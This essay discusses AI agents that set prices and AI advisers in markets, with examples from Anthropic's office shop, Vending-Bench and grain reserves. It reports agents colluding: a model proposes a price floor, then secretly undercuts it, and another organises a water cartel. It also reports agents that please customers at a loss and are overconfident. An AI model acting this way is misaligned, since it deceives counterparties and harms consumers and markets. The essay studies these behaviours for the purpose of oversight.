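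Adding a supervisor helped less. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and it told Claudius never to accept a profit margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund can lose more money than a discount. On a $10 item that cost $6, a 20% discount still leaves a profit of $2, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a loss of $6. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

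Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful made them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Their behavior is hard to count as overriding prices on moral grounds. The agents could see the costs and agreed to low prices because customers asked, not because those customers had a better claim to them.

Cash also came close to misreading a price. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash found suppliers charging $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and offered to fix the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the January price was higher or lower. At $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. The suppliers' quotes showed what onions cost at the time, not what they would cost in January, and a customer who asks for a fixed price may have reason to expect a rise. Another employee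 stopped the deal, but only because a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

### Shopkeepers in a simulation

A simulation can compare models more fairly, because each one runs the same business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the office shop. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Each model's score is its average final balance over five runs. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, from a starting balance of $500, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

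In another version, several agents run machines at the same location. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a round in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If three machines would each have sold 100 bottles at $2.15, and every customer then switched to the cheapest, Sol's profit would rise from $65 to $192. Sol finished that round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200.

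Sol paid close attention to its competitors' prices, unlike Claudius when it priced Coke Zero. This took much more commercial skill, but it does not make the resulting prices more informative. Futurism reported that in an earlier round, Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

The way companies set up such agents also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes simulated markets in which only language models set prices. Some setups led to prices near the monopoly level and others to competitive prices. The competitive setups gave agents summaries of past prices and let them see rivals' prices, which seems to have made it harder for them to settle on a high price. Markets with identical costs and customers could therefore have quite different prices if sellers set up their agents differently.

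### Agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents as buyers in a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Up to 100 agents shop for customers among 300 agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wants empanadas and free parking, for example, her agent searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays. The purchase is worth nothing to her if it lacks either one.

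When the simulation gave each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary search, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. The rule ignored parking and other amenities, which the agents could ask about.

Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

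All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third offer often had almost no chance of being accepted. These figures don't show how much money the habit cost, since the first offer may have been as good as the others. But an agent that pays before the second offer arrives hasn't seen the later prices, so it cannot know whether the first offer was as good.

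Suppose a meal costs $20 to make and is worth $40 to each of 100 customers. Eighty of their agents accept the first offer below $40, and the other 20 compare prices. If the fastest restaurant charges $38, it sells 80 meals and makes a profit of $1,440. If it cuts its price to $25 and wins all 100 customers, it makes only $500. So it keeps charging $38, even if a slower rival offers the same meal for $22. An adviser that saw the $38 price might conclude that meals were scarce, when the restaurant could charge that much because its software replied first.

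Bansal and colleagues likewise expect businesses to invest in faster replies instead of better offers. They did not measure this, because the businesses in their simulation could not learn from earlier sales. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A marketplace could avoid much of the problem by holding all offers for a minute and then showing them together. Feeding America similarly uses sealed bids, so food banks gain nothing by timing their bids well.

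### When mistakes reach the price

A shopping agent's mistakes can harm people other than its customer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, worry that such mistakes could "decouple prices from preferences", so that prices would no longer reflect what people want most. They say this would not happen if each buyer were too small to affect the price and the agents' mistakes were independent and averaged out to zero.

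Suppose 10,000 households each want 5 kilograms of flour a month, and their agents typically order a kilogram too much or too little. If the errors are independent and average zero, they nearly cancel, and total orders are typically off by about 100 kilograms, or 0.2%. Suppose instead that all the households use the same agent, which orders a quarter of a kilogram too much every time. Total orders rise by 5%. If each 1% rise in price closes a 0.5% gap between orders and supply, the price of flour rises by 10%. Millers would take this as a sign that people wanted more bread, and might produce more flour than anyone needed.

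A small shared bias can therefore distort a price more than large individual errors. The preference for first offers is a plausible example, since Bansal and colleagues found it in every model they tested. Giving households a choice of several agents would not help much if all the agents shared that preference.

Hadfield and Koh also think agents could improve markets. Agents can search more easily than people, which should strengthen competition. They cite a theoretical model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. Whether such benefits outweigh the harm from mistakes will depend on how good the agents are and how similar their errors are.

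### Is it unfair to charge more for a snow shovel?

In a 1986 survey, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Most respondents (82%) rated the increase unfair or very unfair. Horton (2023) put the question to GPT-3 in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. He varied the new price and told the model to answer as a person with particular politics, from socialist to libertarian.

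When GPT-3 played people with different political views, the moderates and libertarians accepted a price of $20, while the others called it unfair. None of them accepted $40. Horton also tried saying that the store "changes" the price instead of "raises" it. The wording mattered only for socialists at $20, who called a "raise" very unfair and a "change" merely unfair.

A 2026 version of the paper reports a larger test in which GPT-4 rated prices from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair). When assigned libertarian politics, it rated the same price about 2.3 points higher than when assigned socialist politics. Raising the price from $16 to $100 lowered the rating by only about half a point. The assigned politics alone explained 80% of the variation in the answers, compared with 4% for the price alone. The gap between libertarian and socialist ratings stayed about the same in two sets of reworded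 scenarios and shrank to 1.4 points when the question was translated.

Horton wanted to simulate different kinds of people, so the changing answers suited his purpose, but they would be a problem in an adviser. A retailer and a consumer agency could ask the same model about the same shovel and get opposite answers because someone had given it a different role in each case, perhaps in instructions that neither could see.

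Models also have leanings when nobody assigns them any politics. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had models compare economic policies with different outcomes, and they tended to put employment first. When Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had models divide money between players, most favoured equal splits more strongly than people usually do, but changing the description of the game changed their choices. In Horton's version of such games, GPT-3 with no assigned values instead chose whatever gave the players the most money in total. An adviser's view of a price rise may therefore change when its developer releases a new model.

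### When a leaning changes the facts

A client can accept or reject an adviser's openly stated moral objection to a price, but a leaning that affects the adviser's answers to factual questions is harder to deal with. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 878 questions where supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different answers, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. For each question, a published study supported one side's answer.

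Commercial models were right 72.5% of the time when the evidence favoured intervention and 64.1% when it favoured the market. The gap was about 20 percentage points in health care, averaged over all the models, but only one point in trade. Part of the gap may come from guessing. The evidence favoured intervention on 58% of the questions, and a model that had learned this pattern would guess intervention when unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the reverse, doing about three points better when the evidence favoured the market, and the newest models tended to move in that direction.

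In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) found nearly the opposite leaning. They told 15 models to answer as an "expert academic economist" and compared their answers to 885 questions with those of leading economists. The reasoning of 13 models was closer to that of market-oriented economists. The assigned role may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but they also used different questions and different standards for a correct answer.

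The models in Gürdal and Torul's study also gave higher confidence ratings than the economists, averaging 7.5 out of 10 against 5.8. The models did worst on questions that divided the experts. Rent control after a housing shock or a price cap after a storm could easily be such a question, so a model's confident answer is weak grounds for overriding a price.

Models can also misread prices for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5 reacted strongly to food prices but did not consistently relate them to overall inflation. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but a current model could make a similar mistake if its client showed it only one price.

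The hardware store's owner could separate a moral objection from a factual error by asking the model how many shovels would be left by noon at $15 and at $20, and then which price is fair. The owner could repeat the questions after assigning the model different politics. If only the answer about fairness changes, the difference is one of values, and the owner can decide whose to follow. If the estimates of shovels left also change, the model's factual answers depend on its assigned role, and the owner would do better to check last winter's sales.

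## What does epistemic humility ask of an AI adviser?

When language models answered questions meant for leading economists, they reported more confidence than the economists did. An adviser like that should presumably be humbler, but people mean different things by humility. The adviser could defer to the market price. It could match its confidence to how often it has been right, even if that sometimes means trusting its own model over the price. Or it could recommend only small steps that its client can undo, however confident it is. These approaches can conflict, so telling an adviser to be humble doesn't settle what it should recommend.

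### Deferring because nobody can know enough

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) blamed economists for the inflation of the time. Governments had raised total spending to cure unemployment because the statistics showed spending and employment moving together. Hayek thought the real cause of unemployment was that prices and wages no longer matched what people wanted to buy. Nobody could measure that mismatch, so most economists acted as if only what they could measure mattered.

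Hayek compared the economy to a ball game between well-matched players. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Spectators can't know this, so they can say what kinds of moves to expect but not who will win. Similarly, an adviser could predict that a low price cap on bread will lead to shortages but not calculate what bread should cost. Hayek wanted governments to use such general knowledge as a gardener does, by providing good conditions for growth.

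Hayek is less humble about his own theory in the lecture. He said that nobody could test his explanation of unemployment statistically, but he still thought it was probably true. An adviser that copied this attitude could become very sure of an explanation that no data would ever correct.

The Cosmos Institute argues that people who want to replace prices must show that their system would do better. An entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, but a society that dismantles its price system makes an irreversible bet on everyone's behalf. This is a strong argument against abolishing markets, but it depends mostly on the bet being irreversible, so it has little bearing on an adviser that suggests selling some grain and watching what happens.

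Bubbles are also a hard case for constant deference. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) explains that they are common in housing because people who think prices are too high have no easy way to bet against them. Suppose 100 houses are for sale, 120 optimists would pay $500,000 each, and another 1,000 people think a house is worth $300,000. The optimists bid the price up to $500,000, and the other 1,000 people can only refuse to buy. An adviser that always deferred to market prices would tell a bank that these houses were safe collateral for large loans. If the bank then lent more, the optimists could bid higher, and the adviser would recommend even larger loans.

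*In defence of epistemic modesty* concedes that deferring to other people can also count some opinions twice. Suppose Ana puts the chance of a crash at 80%. Ben thinks it is 40%, but after hearing Ana he says 60%. Carl also thinks it is 40%, but he averages his view with what the other two say and gets 60%. That is higher than the 53% average of their three original opinions because Carl has counted Ana's view once directly and again through Ben.

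### Hard to beat, but not necessarily good

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against routine deference in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, but in its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), he defers to the prices of heavily traded shares. Thousands of well-paid people look for errors in those prices, and anyone who finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the error.

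But a market that nobody can beat may still produce a bad result. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. He argued that investors knew this, so Japanese share prices already reflected the weak economy and nobody could profit by betting on it. Traders couldn't change the policy, and the bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, so the mistake could last for years.

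A government's adviser may therefore see an error that no trader can profit from correcting. The adviser could accept share prices as a good forecast of what will happen under the current policy and still advise the government to change it.

The adviser should also be able to explain why the error has lasted. Alexander's review quotes three explanations from the book. The people in charge may gain nothing by fixing the problem, or they may have no reliable way to learn what others know. The system may also be broken in several places, so that nobody can fix it alone. An adviser that can't point to anything like this has probably missed something.

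The Japanese example is weaker than Yudkowsky thought. He wrote that the country's output had been falling, then grew by 2.3% once the bank began creating much more money in 2013. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found from official figures that output had not been falling, except during the global recession a few years earlier. He saw no clear change in the trend after 2013, and no lasting rise in inflation until 2022, although the bank was aiming for 2%. This doesn't show that the old policy was right, since the new one may have been too weak. But according to *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap*, famous economists had told Japan that ending deflation would be easy. Even if the bank's critics were right that its policy was a mistake, they were too confident about how to fix it.

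Alexander objects that Yudkowsky judges modesty by whether it leads to great achievements, when its purpose is to prevent serious mistakes. Alexander's father used to leave sales presentations for time-share holiday homes convinced he should buy one. The family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he didn't buy. Alexander also worries that "trust your own judgement" is good advice only for people with good judgement, and people with poor judgement may think theirs is good. An AI adviser can partly avoid this problem because its developer can test it on thousands of questions and count its errors.

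### A good record in a changed world

An adviser is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration answers part of Hayek's objection. A spectator who can't examine the players' hearts and muscles can still count how often her predictions come true. The facts she can't measure cause some of her errors, so her record shows how much her ignorance reduces her accuracy, even if she doesn't know which facts she is missing.

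Such a record can also favour the model. If an adviser has predicted the reopening of mines better than traders for ten years, it would be ignoring good evidence, and giving its client worse advice, if it kept deferring to them on that question. The formula for weighting a price and a model by their past errors is based on the same reasoning.

However, a track record is useful only while conditions stay similar, as Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF) learned with rice. Its own review, *今般の米の価格高騰の要因や対応の検証* (2025), compares its demand forecasts with actual demand. For nine years the forecasts were within 2%, and in the last two of those years they were right to the nearest 10,000 tonnes. The ministry then forecast 6.82 million tonnes for 2023/24 and 6.74 million for 2024/25, but actual demand was 7.05 million and 7.11 million.

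The ministry's forecast assumed that the long decline in rice eaten per person would continue. It left out returning tourists, who ate about 35,000 tonnes more in 2023/24 than the year before, and a hot summer that damaged the grain, so that shops needed about 100,000 tonnes more brown rice to supply the same amount of white rice. An adviser calibrated on the previous nine years would have trusted the forecast almost completely.

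By January 2025 the price of rice in Japan was almost 80% higher than a year earlier, but the ministry still said that the country had enough rice and that the problem was distribution, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The price was a warning, because such a large rise would be surprising if the forecast were as accurate as usual. An adviser has no track record in an unprecedented situation, but it can notice when a price moves far outside the range its model predicts, and give the model less weight.

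### Small steps

Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the standard treatment, a bright light box, did not help her. He thought much more light might work but couldn't find a study of it, so he spent about $600 and hung up 130 light bulbs. Her symptoms mostly went away that winter. One person's recovery is weak evidence that this would help others, but the test was cheap and easy to undo, so he didn't need to settle whether he could know better than doctors before trying it.

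Small trials are often worthwhile even when an adviser is confident. Suppose a policy will gain $100 million if the adviser's model is right and lose $200 million if it is wrong. A trial at 5% of full scale would show whether the model is right, and would lose only $10 million if it is wrong. The table gives the expected results in millions of dollars. The last column assumes that waiting for the trial loses $30 million of the gain from a good policy.

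| Chance that the model is right | Adopt the policy at once | Run the trial first | Run the trial first, with costly delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −20 | 56 | 38 |
| 90% | 70 | 89 | 62 |

If an adviser's model has a 60% chance of being right, the adviser should recommend a trial of the policy rather than full adoption or no action. At 90%, a trial is still better than full adoption unless delay would cause large losses. Even a cautious adviser therefore needs a calibrated estimate of its model's reliability to decide whether to wait.

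In an emergency there may be no time for a trial. The Texas grid operator could not spend a month testing power cuts in one town while the whole grid was close to collapse. An adviser can still recommend that an emergency order expire automatically unless somebody renews it. Texas kept electricity at its maximum price for more than a day after the last power cuts it had ordered, and an expiry date might have prevented that.

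### A 40% rise in the price of grain

Suppose the price of grain in a country has risen 40%, from $250 to $350 a tonne. People there eat 100,000 tonnes a month, the government has 200,000 tonnes in reserve, and the next harvest is five months away. The government asks its adviser whether to release some of the reserve. Using a model based on harvest reports and past consumption, the adviser finds no shortage.

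Deferring to the price here can mean intervening in the market. If the price reflects a real shortage, the government has a reason to release grain. If it keeps its reserve closed because its model shows enough grain, it is overriding the price.

In 2024, Japan's government refused to release any of its 910,000 tonnes of rice because it expected the new harvest to end the shortage, according to the Food Security Portal. The agriculture ministry's review later found that production had fallen short of demand by 6–8% in 2023/24 and by 4–5% the next year. Prices roughly doubled. Inoue's *Rice at a Crossroads* explains that people hardly cut back on a staple food when its price rises, so a small shortage can raise the price a lot. The Japan Times reported that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba admitted the government had assumed production was adequate without enough analysis.

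The adviser first checks whether grain is scarce now or traders expect it to become scarce. If grain for delivery after the harvest still costs $250, traders expect the problem to end soon. If prices have also risen in neighbouring countries, local hoarding is unlikely to be the main cause. The adviser also checks whether traders expect the government to release grain, because the price would then understate the shortage. If each 1% rise in price closes a gap equal to 0.2% of consumption, a 40% rise suggests a shortage of 8% of consumption, or 8,000 tonnes a month. Covering that until the harvest would take 40,000 tonnes, a fifth of the reserve.

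The adviser doesn't know how much grain farmers and merchants are storing. Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF) had assumed that watching the large rice collectors was enough, but farmers sold them 340,000 tonnes less of the 2024 crop than of the 2023 crop and sold far more through other routes. In 2025 the ministry asked all registered traders for their purchases, sales and stocks, and only about a fifth replied, according to MAFF's *米の安定供給に向けた対応* (2026). The adviser should also tell the government that neither the price nor the model shows which families are skipping meals.

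The adviser's model gives an 80% chance that the country has enough grain and that hoarding and fear have raised the price. But the model was right in only 12 of the 20 past price jumps for which it gave a probability this high. The adviser therefore reports 60%, and adds that with only 20 cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. It also tells the government that the price implies a shortage of 8,000 tonnes a month while the model finds none, because a single blended estimate of 3,000 or 4,000 tonnes would hide the disagreement. Finally, it warns that the model would miss grain that had spoiled after the harvest.

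The adviser proposes a four-week trial in which the government sells extra grain equal to 1% of normal consumption in half of the country's towns, chosen at random. This takes about 500 tonnes. If grain is really short, the price in those towns should fall by only about $12 and rise again when the sales stop. If merchants are hoarding, the sales may convince them that the price has peaked. They would then sell too, and the price might fall to $300 and stay there. It would be better to choose towns that are far apart, because merchants could buy the cheaper grain and take it to other towns, which would make hoarding look like a real shortage.

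The government should sell directly to shops and bakeries and check that the grain has arrived. Japan auctioned about 310,000 tonnes of reserve rice to collectors in March and April 2025, but only about a tenth had reached shops and caterers by early May. Anyone who judged the release by April's shop prices would have wrongly concluded that more rice made no difference. Average prices fell from June, after the government started selling directly to retailers, though the average included the cheap reserve rice.

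Before the trial starts, the adviser states what would change its mind. If the price in the chosen towns stays within $20 of the price elsewhere and recovers afterwards, it will accept that the shortage is real and recommend releasing 8,000 tonnes a month. If the price falls by more than $40 and stays down, it will recommend keeping most of the reserve. For any result in between, it will ask for a longer trial.

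If people were already going hungry, four weeks would be too long to wait. The adviser could then recommend immediately starting to release 8,000 tonnes a month, even though it still thought the country probably had enough grain. An unnecessary release would use up at most a fifth of the reserve, but people could die if a necessary one were delayed.

The government can partly undo a release by buying grain back later. Japan released 590,000 tonnes of rice in 2025. By August 2026, the price of a five-kilogram bag had fallen from more than 4,000 yen to about 3,000, helped by a bumper crop, according to IntelliNews' *Japan plans rice buyback as surplus grows and prices slide* (2026). The government then decided to buy back 210,000 tonnes (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt to Buy Back 210,000 Tons of Rice after Stockpile Release*, 2026). If the harvest had failed instead, Japan would have faced a shortage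 with about two-thirds of its reserve gone.

### Who decides?

Under the rules in MAFF's *米の備蓄政策について* (2025), a council discusses the harvest, stocks, consumption and prices when rice is short, and then the minister decides whether to release the reserve. An AI adviser could do much of the council's work and leave the decision to the minister, who could reject its advice.

Ministers sometimes reject an adviser's recommendation for bad reasons. The Food Security Portal attributes Japan's inaction in 2024 to politics, because releasing rice would have lowered the price received by farmers, who generally support the governing party. If the adviser's recommendations are public, voters can at least see when a minister rejects one and ask why.

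A minister who approves every recommendation creates a different problem, because the adviser then controls the reserve in practice, although nobody decided to give it that power. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek warned that when people mistakenly believe some power would be beneficial, they tend to give an authority new power to coerce others. He was also uneasy about the influence of prizewinners, and in his *Banquet speech* (1974) he half-seriously proposed that laureates swear never to exceed their competence in public. An AI adviser that thirty governments followed would have more influence than any laureate, and one error in its model could empty all thirty reserves.

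The number of refusals doesn't show whether a minister is still judging the advice for herself. If she has never refused, the advice may have been good, or she may have stopped reading it. Her ministry could find out by occasionally giving her a recommendation with a deliberate mistake, and stopping the order if she signs it. It could also have officials write down their own estimate of the shortage before they see the adviser's. After a few harvests, the ministry would know when its officials tend to be right and the adviser wrong, which would give the minister better grounds for refusing than a feeling that the number looks odd.
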